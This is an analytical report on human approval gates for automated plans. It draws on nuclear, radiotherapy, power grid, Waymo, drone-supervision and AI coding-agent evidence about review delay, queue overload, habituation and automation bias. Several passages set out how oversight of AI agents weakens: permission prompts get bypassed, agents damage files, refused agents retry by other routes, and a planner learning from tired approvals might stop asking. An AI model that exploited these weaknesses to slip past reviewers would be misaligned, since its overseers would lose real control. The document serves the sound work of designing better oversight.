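The reactor makes steam in the same vessel that holds the fuel. If water is escaping and the high-pressure injection system can't replace it fast enough, large low-pressure pumps can refill the vessel, but only after its pressure drops. The automatic depressurisation system lowers the pressure by opening relief valves. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's training text, *General Electric Systems Technology Manual* (2011), the system at a typical plant opens the valves only when two separate measurements indicate low water, at least one low-pressure pump is running, and a timer has counted 105 seconds.

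The delay gives the high-pressure system a chance to restore the water level and gives the operator time to judge whether depressurisation is needed. According to the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, on rule changes for this equipment, rapid depressurisation is among the most severe transients that the vessel can undergo. If the reactor has failed to shut down, the resulting cooling also makes its power harder to control. Some emergency procedures therefore instruct operators to prevent depressurisation. The signals may also be wrong, which an older NRC document gives as another reason for the delay.

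The operator can press a reset button to restart the 105-second countdown, or use an inhibit switch to disable the automatic action until somebody restores it. Either of the system's two independent divisions can open the valves, so the operator has to reset or inhibit both. If the water level recovers during the delay, the timer resets automatically.

The reset button seems especially worth using in other veto windows. It gives an operator who has noticed the countdown but hasn't decided more time without having to refuse the action. With the review times assumed in the pump example, about 42% of reviews would still be unfinished after 105 seconds, but only about 15% after 210. However, the vessel may be losing water throughout the extension. An operator who inhibits the system also becomes responsible for depressurising by hand if necessary.

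Reactor crews have a much easier task than reviewing a new plan, so those percentages shouldn't be read as estimates for them. The action is the same every time, the operator mostly has to judge whether the water level is recovering, and written procedures settle some cases in advance. A 105-second window would give far less protection if the operator had never seen the plan.

Actions that depend on a person can also be automated later, as happened with this system. In the older NRC document, the automatic logic needed a signal of high pressure in the drywell, the structure around the reactor vessel. Some accidents don't produce that signal directly, and for those, the operators had to depressurise the vessel by hand. The later safety evaluation describes typical plants in which a second timer bypasses the missing signal, so the vessel eventually depressurises even if the operators do nothing.

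### When the plan goes stale during review

Delay can cause harm by making the system miss a deadline, but a plan can also become outdated during review, even if approval comes in time. Radiotherapy has the best measurements of how plans become outdated, because clinicians can scan the patient before and after the review.

In online adaptive radiotherapy, staff scan the patient at the start of a session and software proposes a new treatment plan for that day's anatomy. Clinicians correct the outlines of the organs and the target, the software calculates the dose, and the clinicians review and approve the result. The patient lies on the treatment couch throughout, and the anatomy keeps changing. *Adaptation Time as a Determinant of the Dosimetric Effectiveness*, a study of bladder cancer treatment, cites reports that the bladder fills by an average of 2.1 to 4.0 millilitres a minute. It also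 cites earlier reports of durations of 11.9 to 34.1 minutes on machines that use X-ray scans and 19.1 to 106.4 minutes on machines that use magnetic resonance imaging.

These durations include more than the review. *Feasibility of Conebeam CT-based online adaptive radiotherapy for neoadjuvant treatment* reports that, for rectal cancer, the process from the first scan to the verification scan took 20 minutes on average, and the treatment took 4. At the filling rates above, a bladder would gain about 40 to 80 millilitres in those 20 minutes.

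Researchers can measure how out of date a plan has become by comparing the scan it was based on with one taken just before treatment. In *Quantification and dosimetric impact of intra‐fractional bladder changes*, Valencia Lozano, Buss and colleagues (2025) outlined the bladder on both scans from 183 sessions with ten patients. In *Intra-adaptational changes in online adaptive radiotherapy*, Malygina, Auerbach and colleagues (2025) studied 155 sessions with eight prostate cancer patients. Both studies examined how far the dose the patient would actually get differed from the dose the clinicians approved.

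*Fractionation versus Adaptation for Compensation of Target Volume Changes* (Pöttgen, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2023) studied bladder cancer patients whose plans had safety margins of 5 to 10 millimetres around the target. It found that deformation of the target during the session reduced the benefit of adapting the plan, as measured by the equivalent uniform dose, a single number that summarises an uneven dose across the target. The review delay therefore removed some of that benefit. Adapting may still have been worthwhile, because the alternative is a plan based on anatomy from days or weeks earlier, and the study puts the margins needed to cover movement between sessions at 15 to 25 millimetres.

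One of the two main ways clinics deal with staleness is to check again. In one session of the rectal cancer study, the verification scan showed that a large gas pocket had moved the target out of the planned dose, so staff restarted the whole procedure. In another session, staff could correct a smaller shift by moving the couch. Restarting is safe, but it begins another 20 minutes in which the anatomy can change. If conditions change faster than the team can review, the team could keep restarting indefinitely.

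The plan can also be written to tolerate delay. *Feasibility of magnetic resonance guided radiotherapy for the treatment of bladder cancer* describes how clinicians used data from similar patients to choose margins that allowed for the bladder filling during the procedure. However, a wider margin exposes more healthy tissue. A planner in a chemical plant could similarly write its plan for the state predicted at the time of approval. If a tank is draining and the review usually takes three minutes, the plan should suit the level predicted for three minutes after it is written.

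Some of that time was useful. For one rectal cancer patient, the synthetic image that the software used for planning had a small error in three of five sessions, and staff had to correct the target outline extensively. A faster process without people would have needed another way to find that error.

### Manual control in the Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. In its final report, published by the association of European transmission operators (ENTSO-E, 2026), a 49-member expert panel found that oscillations, weak voltage control, generator disconnections and several other factors together caused the blackout by producing a runaway rise in voltage.

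One of these factors was the manual switching of shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. According to the panel's press briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), about 58% of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators couldn't connect the rest in time because switching by hand takes time. They had disconnected some reactors only minutes before, when oscillations had pushed the voltage down.

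Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that voltages began to climb at 12:32:00 and that a transformer near Granada tripped at 12:32:57, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. The grid lost another 727 megawatts at 12:33:16 and 928 more in the next two seconds. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, which pushed the voltage higher. By 12:33:19, the Iberian grid was losing synchronization with the rest of Europe.

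The operators had 57 seconds between the start of the rise and the first big loss. With an approval gate, they would not have had to choose a reactor or enter the command, but they would still have had to notice the problem, understand it and decide. If their reviews had taken as long as the ones assumed for the pump, about seven in ten would have run past the 57 seconds, even if detection, planning and switching had been instant. The comparison is only rough, because Spain had manual control with no gate. The blackout is therefore evidence about human speed in general, not about the quality of anyone's review.

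Automatic execution helps only if the action suits the problem, so it might not have saved the grid. Spain and Portugal had fully automatic defences, which disconnect customers when the grid's frequency drops. These worked as designed but didn't stop the collapse, because they were built for a shortage of generation and the problem was excess voltage. In the panel's simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, which suggests that faster switching might have helped.

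Accounts of the panel's recommendations also differ. Power Magazine reports that the panel wants grid operators to control shunt reactors automatically. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports a more cautious recommendation, that such situations need detailed analysis and perhaps a common European approach. Enlit also quotes Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, which denied that it had failed and said it was already carrying out many of the recommendations.

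The operators had more time in the half hour before the collapse. Oscillations ran from 12:03 to 12:08 and again from 12:19 to 12:22. Operators in Spain and France responded by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. In the panel's view, this damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) argues that the repeated oscillations showed that the operators had treated only the symptoms. Iberdrola and Endesa, two power companies with generators in Spain, paid for that review and have an interest in how much blame falls on the grid operator.

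EPRI also describes a version of the stale-plan problem. Control rooms typically run software every five, ten or fifteen minutes to work out what would happen if a line or generator failed. On the morning of the blackout, operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage. In one ten-minute period, they disconnected 17 shunt reactors, connected 5 lines and changed two settings on a direct-current link. At that rate, the grid changes before the next analysis is ready. It isn't clear which tools the Spanish control room had, but any approval gate that relied on this kind of periodic analysis would have the same problem. The operator would have to either wait up to fifteen minutes for a new analysis or judge the plan using outdated information about the grid.

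Designers and operators partly determine how much time people have to respond. Spain let its 400-kilovolt grid run at up to 435 kilovolts in some conditions, while the rules only required generators to stay connected up to 435 or 440. That left very little margin between ordinary operation and the first disconnection. EPRI recommends running the grid with enough margin to give people time to identify a problem and respond. In a chemical plant, a larger tank also gives people more time because it takes longer to empty.

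### Which time scales leave room for a gate?

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A-CPES*, propose matching human oversight of AI agents in power grids to the time available. They would keep agents out of the protection and frequency controls that work within milliseconds or seconds. For tasks that take seconds to minutes, such as automatic voltage control, a person would set limits in advance and the agent would act within them, asking for help if it had to go outside them. For decisions that take minutes to hours, such as revising the day's generation schedule, a person would give approval at checkpoints. For plans made hours or days ahead, a person could review every one. The framework is conceptual and not supported by measurements, but it would not require approval of each action in voltage control, which moved too fast for people in Spain.

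The pump calculation gives a rough estimate of the lower boundary. With a median review of 90 seconds and a spread of 0.8, keeping late reviews to 5% requires about 5.6 minutes for the review alone. Adding the 208 seconds for detection, planning and action brings the available time needed to about nine minutes, or about thirteen if only 1% of reviews can be late. These totals are reassuringly close to the ten-minute rule of thumb in process safety, but slower reviews would raise the boundary a lot. With a five-minute median, the 5% target would require about 22 minutes in total.

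With less than about a minute available, a gate on each action effectively prevents action, so people can only approve the rules beforehand. Between one and ten minutes, a gate is plausible only for short plans that the operator already knows, with someone at the desk and an early trigger. The reflux pump falls in this range, but a veto window would suit it better if a mistaken start is easy to undo. From about ten minutes to an hour, there should be time for most single reviews. With several hours, there is time for a second opinion or a fresh simulation, and the main risk is that the plan will be out of date.

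These boundaries apply to one plan at a time. Zhang and colleagues point out that even a fifteen-minute cycle can be too fast if a person has to digest a new plan each time. An approval step that works for one pump failure a month could fail if it were needed every day.

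## What does reviewing demand of operators?

Reviewing gets much harder when plans arrive every few minutes, or when the operator has approved so many similar ones that reading the next seems pointless.

### Requests as a queue

Suppose requests arrive at a rate λ, each review takes an average time s, and c reviewers share the work. Their utilisation, meaning the share of their time that they spend reviewing, is

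ρ = λs/c.

Ten reviewers who take 30 seconds per request on average can handle 20 requests a minute between them. If 16 a minute arrive, utilisation is 80%. Even so, a request will sometimes arrive when all ten reviewers are busy, because requests bunch together by chance and some reviews run long.

The standard queueing model assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of each other, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. The average wait before a review starts is then

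W = C/(c/s − λ).

C is the chance that every reviewer is busy when a request arrives. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out how to calculate it for telephone exchanges in the 1910s. The denominator is the spare capacity. At 16 requests a minute, C is 0.41 and the spare capacity is 4 requests a minute, so the average wait is about a tenth of a minute, or 6 seconds.

| Requests per minute | Utilisation | Share that have to wait | Average wait |
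|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60% | 10% | Under 1 second |
| 16 | 80% | 41% | 6 seconds |
| 18 | 90% | 67% | 20 seconds |
| 19 | 95% | 83% | 50 seconds |
| 24 | Over 100% | Eventually all | Keeps growing |

Raising the rate from 16 to 19 requests a minute increases the work by less than a fifth but makes the wait about eight times as long. At 24, the reviewers fall behind by four requests every minute. After an hour, 240 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait 12 minutes. If the rate then drops back to 16, the reviewers need another hour to clear the backlog.

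Small teams do worse at the same utilisation because there is no colleague to take the next request. When a single operator is busy 80% of the time with 30-second reviews, requests wait two minutes on average, compared with six seconds for a larger team. In a control room where a plan arrives every three minutes and the only operator needs an average of 90 seconds to review it, the operator is free half the time, but the average wait is still 90 seconds. That is nearly half of the 206 seconds available for review after the reflux pump failed.

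Careful reviewing can also lengthen the queue, because a refused plan often comes back in another form, as it does in OperAItor. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, notes that AI agents are designed to try another route after a user refuses a request. Suppose 16 new plans a minute reach the ten reviewers, who refuse one in five of all plans, including revised ones, and every refusal produces a revised plan. They must then review 16/0.8 = 20 plans a minute, the most they can handle, instead of the 16 they would review if they refused none.

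The assumption that requests are independent fits safety-critical systems worst. A dip in supply voltage can stop dozens of motors in the same second, and a bad sensor can cause errors in every diagnosis that relies on it. If 100 requests reach the ten reviewers at once, the average wait is about two minutes and the last request waits four and a half. If no other requests arrive that hour, utilisation is just 8%, so a manager who staffs the gate based on average utilisation would conclude that it has far too many reviewers.

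When requests share a cause, a single decision may settle them all, but only if somebody notices that they are related and the system can apply one answer to all of them.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, in effect had an approval gate for such intersections. Waymo (2026) explained in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they can cross safely. A car that asks waits for an answer, which usually comes promptly.

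The approval gate worked for the first few hours. Some traffic signals had failed by noon, and the cars were crossing those intersections without notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning cars to the depot, but only because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections for a reply, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park the cars or bring them back.

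Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They had 1,593 stoppages, which the regulator defines as stops of at least 120 seconds in which the car can't proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff retrieved the remaining cars by hand.

The gate did not cause all of these stops. Waymo says the count may include stops caused by erratic drivers, congestion from the blackout or routine traffic, and that nobody can be sure a car needed help unless an expert reviews the stop. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported in a summary that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, apparently because it counted stops as cars.

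In a blog post a few days later, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo added that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. It said it had introduced the confirmation rule out of caution during its early deployment, and that the rule had worked in smaller outages. The fleet had since grown too large for it. This mistake seems easy to repeat, because nobody has a reason to revisit a gate that works well at a small scale.

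Waymo has since begun alerting staff when requests about dead signals rise suddenly, so that they can react sooner. It also lets staff mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests, because one decision about the region replaces many about single intersections.

The filing doesn't give the number of requests, the response times, or how often a reviewer told a car not to cross, so readers can't weigh the traffic jams against any collisions the confirmations may have prevented.

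San Francisco's records also show some of the effects on other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written also on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency departments, identifies 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew. In seven incidents, cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. The agency thinks these counts are too low because its staff put running the service ahead of writing reports.

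An overloaded gate does not explain every incident. Firefighters had to move a Waymo car at the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests. But the ambulance set out at 5:14 p.m., when answers were already slow. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. A lingering backlog would explain that timing, although cars were also still returning through the dark streets.

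The first queue led to a second, made up of phone calls. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold. One dispatcher was on hold for most of a 53-minute call. Plans for an overloaded approval gate should therefore also cover the calls it will generate.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo blamed the surge in requests for the slow remote assistance and hotline. According to SFCTA, staff had retrieved at least 63 cars by hand. Waymo wouldn't tell the city's supervisors how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would increase capacity. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* offers another explanation, that the cars lost contact with their base when the 5G network failed, but this does not appear in Waymo's filing.

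Waymo separately reported that in February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 agents could answer 140 a minute. The 829 cars would have exceeded that rate if each had sent one request every five minutes. This is only a rough illustration, because the cars weren't all out at once, the agents also served other cities and the staffing in December may have been different. Still, a ratio of agents to vehicles that is adequate on a normal day can be far too low when one cause affects a whole district.

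In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a law professor who writes about automated driving, speculates that poor handling of the queue of requests may have made the jams worse. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have had to free particular cars first. Answering requests in order of arrival would then waste reviews on cars that were still blocked. The same could happen in a plant if the operator approves a downstream restart before the plan that restores the feed.

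Politicians have since taken up the issue. In March 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) published an investigation of remote assistance at driverless-car companies and criticised inconsistent safety practices and a lack of transparency. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor asked the state for new standards after Waymo cars were involved in gridlock on the Fourth of July, though that gridlock may have had a different cause. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the engineer Missy Cummings, who has studied since the 2000s how many vehicles one person can supervise, calls for federal rules that would require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

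### How busy can an operator be?

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, started from a simple formula for the number of robots one person can handle:

N = T/I + 1.

T is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance drops too low, and I is how long the operator needs to put it right. If a robot runs for ten minutes and needs one minute of attention, one person can handle 11. But this assumes that the operator turns to each robot the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell added the waiting time, W:

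N = T/(I + W) + 1.

With an average wait of one minute, the same operator can handle only six.

An experiment then measured the waits. Twelve participants, most with some military or piloting background, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. Each group of three used a different display. The simplest was a table of times, and another suggested schedule changes. The most automated one armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds. No group had a pure approval gate.

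Participants took an average of 82 seconds to deal with a drone once they had turned to it. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds while the participant was busy with another one. Waits were longest, at 264 seconds on average, when the participant was free but hadn't noticed that a drone needed attention. These unnoticed waits made up 63% of the waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

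Including the waits in the formula cut the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, with the smallest drop for the automatic display with its veto window. The simulation ran several times faster than real time and each group had only three people, so the exact figures shouldn't be applied to a control room. But the queue model probably leaves out a large part of the delay there too. In the model, an idle reviewer starts on the next request immediately, and these participants often didn't.

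Participants performed worst with the display that highlighted periods when they would probably be overloaded and recommended schedule changes to avoid them. They became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. A planner that keeps offering small improvements for approval could distract a plant operator in the same way.

The veto window also had a drawback. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), an earlier report on what appears to be the same experiment, reports that the most automated display had the best results on several measures but led to more attacks on friendly targets.

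Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became much worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. If each review takes 90 seconds, an operator who does nothing else reaches 70% at 28 reviews an hour. Most control-room operators have other work, and if alarms, phone calls and rounds already take half of each hour, only eight reviews fit under the limit. Too little work can also be a problem, because bored operators lose track of what the system is doing.

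Waits also rise with workload for reasons other than queueing. *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) reports an experiment with 74 participants in which the busier ones were slower to turn to a vehicle that needed them. Adding this relationship to a computer simulation of the task made the simulation reproduce the results more accurately. The 50-second wait in the queue example, with reviewers busy 95% of the time, is therefore probably an underestimate.

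### What repetition does to review

AI coding agents now provide far more data on repeated approvals than any control room. In Claude Code, for example, a language model writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave a later figure of 97%.

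Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have bypassed permissions or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents causing trouble with users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had switched on automatic approval. Some users accept that risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. If prompts come too often, people turn them off, and the designer can't count on even an inattentive check.

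Anthropic also tested whether attention declines. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. One prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Testers refused about 17% of these commands when they came early in a session, but only about 5% when they came after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was making the case for a feature that replaces these prompts, and the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. The drop may also be partly due to who the testers were, since someone who clicks through 50 prompts quickly may have been careless from the start. But habituation can't be the main problem. Even early in a session, testers let through about five out of six dangerous commands, so shorter sessions would help only a little.

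*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from their earliest to their latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient with everyone.

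Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also reduced their comments most. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because reviewers comment mainly to point out problems. If the agents' code improved, reviewers would approve more and comment less, however carefully they read. All the agents received updates during the year, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly.

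The median time from submission to review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues suggest that the code mostly sat in a queue, since reviewers were commenting less. A longer time to review therefore doesn't show that the review was thorough.

Hospitals have had a similar problem for decades with prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations but lets them override the warnings. Here the software checks the human's plan, the reverse of an approval gate, but in both cases the easiest click lets the action go ahead. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Jessica Ancker and colleagues found in 2017 that clinicians became less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during the same patient visit.

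### Why a high approval rate proves little

A 97% approval rate doesn't show whether anyone is reading the prompts. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 requests are bad. A reviewer who refuses exactly those 30 approves 97%, but so does one who refuses 30 good requests and approves all the bad ones. Telling these reviewers apart requires knowing which requests were bad.

The same objection applies to the hospital figures. In 2014, Karen Nanji and colleagues judged about half of the overrides they examined in outpatient care to be appropriate. Many warnings concern a drug the patient has taken safely for years, so a doctor who obeyed every warning would provide worse care.

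Claude Code users also treat requests differently by type, refusing 3% of requests to run a single command but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Intervention plans in a plant probably resemble Claude's plans more than single commands, which is encouraging. However, users may refuse a software plan because they would prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't show that they are good at spotting dangerous plans.

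Experience can also change how people supervise without making them careless. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users more often turned on automatic approval but also interrupted the agent more. They may have moved from checking each request to watching the work and stepping in. In a plant, this would be reasonable only for actions the operator can undo.

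However, participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described becoming less careful over time and skipping reviews when they were tired or short of time. According to the study, repeated approval may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure rather than growing trust. A planner that learns from approvals could therefore treat repeated approvals from tired operators as proof that they want an action, and stop asking about it even if nobody has ever judged it properly.

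Better evidence would come from planting bad plans among the real requests and counting how many the operators refuse. The results would also have to include the good plans they refused, because otherwise an operator who refused everything would get a perfect score.

### Losing practice

Nobody seems to have measured how years of approving plans instead of writing them affect plant operators' skills, so the evidence comes from people who work with other kinds of automation.

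In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation turned off. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly still good, but they had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. This is worrying for approval gates because the tasks that planning software takes over, diagnosing a fault and choosing a response, are also mental work.

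A Polish study published in 2025 looked at doctors who had begun using AI to help find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% within months of its introduction. The study didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so something else may have changed at the same time.

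Reviewing might preserve more skill than watching automation if operators work out a diagnosis before approving the plan. Operators who only compare the plan with the software's explanation get very little practice. Regular simulator sessions in which operators write the plan themselves would help, but the owner should count these sessions as part of the staff time needed to run the gate.

The loss may also make the gate less effective over time. The first reviewers have spent a decade running the plant by hand, but ten years later most reviewers may have only ever approved plans. A trial with today's experienced operators wouldn't reveal this decline.

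### Responsibility without control

Holding operators responsible for the plans they approve is fair only if they had the information, time and authority to reject them. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls a person who takes the blame for an outcome they had little control over a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

In 31 of the file-damage reports about coding agents, the approval prompt lacked information the user needed. It typically showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. For instance, a user might approve a routine-looking installation script and so authorise whatever code it contained. In a control room, a request to "execute recovery sequence 4" would be just as uninformative if the sequence had changed since the operator last read it.

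Reviewers can lack time even when the display is excellent. If 24 requests a minute reach reviewers who can handle 20, some will have to hurry, cut corners or leave requests unanswered, however conscientious they are. The owner decided how many people to employ and how many actions needed approval, so blaming the reviewer for a request that went wrong would miss the cause. Reviewers also need a way to report overload and a planned response, such as calling in more staff or suspending the service, as Waymo eventually did.

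*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) would put more of the responsibility on the organisation. It proposes that a bank make a testable claim about each AI agent it uses. At one level of autonomy, a person approves every material action and sees exactly what it will affect, and the bank's claim fails if the approval logs show reflexive acceptance. Careless approvals would then count against the bank's arrangements as well as the employee who gave them. An auditor would need more than the log to establish carelessness, though, because justified approvals can produce an identical log.

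## How well do operators tell good plans from bad ones, and what helps them?

An operator at an approval gate can make two kinds of mistake. A false approval lets through a plan that makes matters worse, such as lowering the reflux drum's target level while the drum is leaking. A false rejection stops a plan that would have helped, such as starting a working spare pump.

Experiments that count only one of these errors can mislead, because a reviewer can always reduce one of them by becoming more suspicious or more trusting. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1950s, separates skill from suspicion. If H is the share of bad plans that a reviewer rejects and F is the share of good plans that they reject, their skill is

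d′ = z(H) − z(F).

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of zero. The table shows three hypothetical reviewers who each judge 1,000 plans, 30 of them bad.

| Reviewer | Rejects bad plans | Rejects good plans | False approvals | False rejections | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 80% | 20% | 6 | 194 | 1.68 |
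| Trusting | 50% | 5% | 15 | about 49 | 1.64 |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 15 | 485 | 0 |

The cautious and trusting reviewers are almost equally good at telling the plans apart. A manager who tested them only on bad plans would think the cautious reviewer much better than the trusting one, and would see no difference between the trusting reviewer and the one who guesses. If a new display raises the rejection of bad plans from 50% to 80%, the results for good plans are also needed to tell whether it helped people see the faults or only made them warier.

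### Pilots and faulty clearances

The most direct test of consent comes from *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), in which 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents. The pilots had to decide whether to let the automation carry out each clearance, an instruction from air traffic control. Every descent contained a different conflict that should have made them refuse or step in.

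Some conflicts were in the clearance itself, and Olson and Sarter (1999) call these goal conflicts in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*. The clearance might clash with a regulation or another constraint on the flight, or it might be impossible to follow, such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance was acceptable but the automation did more than the pilot expected, did less, or did the job in an unwanted way.

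The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop the action. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, which they were most likely to miss when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives an example of automation doing too much. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers delete all the altitude restrictions programmed for the descent. That makes sense if the aircraft will now land from the opposite direction, but not if it is switching to a parallel runway, because the controller still expects the aircraft to meet the restrictions. Pilots often don't notice the deletion because they have no reason to look for it.

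Olson's explanation is that pilots in highly automated cockpits have largely stopped scanning all their instruments and instead check particular readings to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. These checks work well for finding a missing action, but an extra one appears where the pilots aren't looking. An operator who approves the start of a spare pump will probably check that the pump started. If the same command also switched the reflux controller to manual, the operator could easily miss it. A gate should therefore list everything a plan will change, including changes the software makes routinely.

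Listing the changes is not enough if the list is hard to read. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the computer page showing an error still missed it. The page was full of similar-looking numbers.

Olson also describes a 1999 simulator study, apparently the same experiment, of a system that loads clearances automatically. Without it, a pilot enters the new altitude by hand and is likely to notice the old one. Pilots with automatic loading knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to detect an order to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft then climbed, some looked for a fault in the autopilot. An approval step that releases a prepared command has the same drawback.

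The experiment compared graphic displays with text. Olson's dissertation on this work, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), attributes poor detection to factors including time pressure, high trust in air traffic control and low trust in automation. It does not list the type of display, so the choice between graphics and text presumably mattered less. Pilots who trusted air traffic control had little reason to question its orders. The effect of distrusting automation is harder to explain. One guess is that pilots who distrust it use it less and have a poorer idea of what it will do.

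The pilots were experienced and doing a familiar job, so the result is hard to dismiss. However, it covers only false approval, because every descent contained a conflict. The detection results can't show how often the same pilots would have objected to an acceptable clearance.

### What pilots say they prefer

Olson and Sarter had earlier surveyed 206 airline pilots about management by consent, management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, most often citing control as the reason. In the same survey, 78.2% said that automation had surprised them at some point.

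Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time pressure or workload was high and when the task was not critical. The first two conditions fit the experiment fairly well, since consent worked worst under time pressure. But a pilot can be short of time on a critical task, in which case the time pressure favours management by exception and the criticality favours consent.

Substantial numbers of pilots in the survey also said that overriding automation that acts by itself was too easy, too difficult or both. According to Olson, more than 75% of the override problems reported in a study of pilots of highly automated aircraft involved reprogramming the system rather than taking manual control. A plant operator could have the same trouble, because stopping a sequence may take one button while getting the software to do something else may take several minutes.

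The pilots in the experiment had the control that the surveyed pilots wanted, yet they often let the wrong action through. It is reasonable to prefer consent for the sake of control, but that preference is not evidence that consent catches errors.

### Automation bias

People tend to rely on a machine's output instead of looking at the evidence themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. It leads to omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the machine didn't point it out, and commission errors, where a person follows the machine's wrong advice despite contrary evidence. A false approval is normally a commission error, but an omission error can also cause one, as when a validator raises no warning and the operator takes that to mean the plan is safe.

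In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simplified flying task with or without an automated aid. Students without the aid missed 3% of the events they were supposed to catch. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though the correct readings were on the screen.

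Professional experience doesn't remove the problem. A year earlier, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator. The system falsely announced an engine fire while the engine's other instruments read normally. Almost all the pilots shut the engine down, and many later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had never appeared. A reviewer's account of why they approved a plan may therefore be unreliable.

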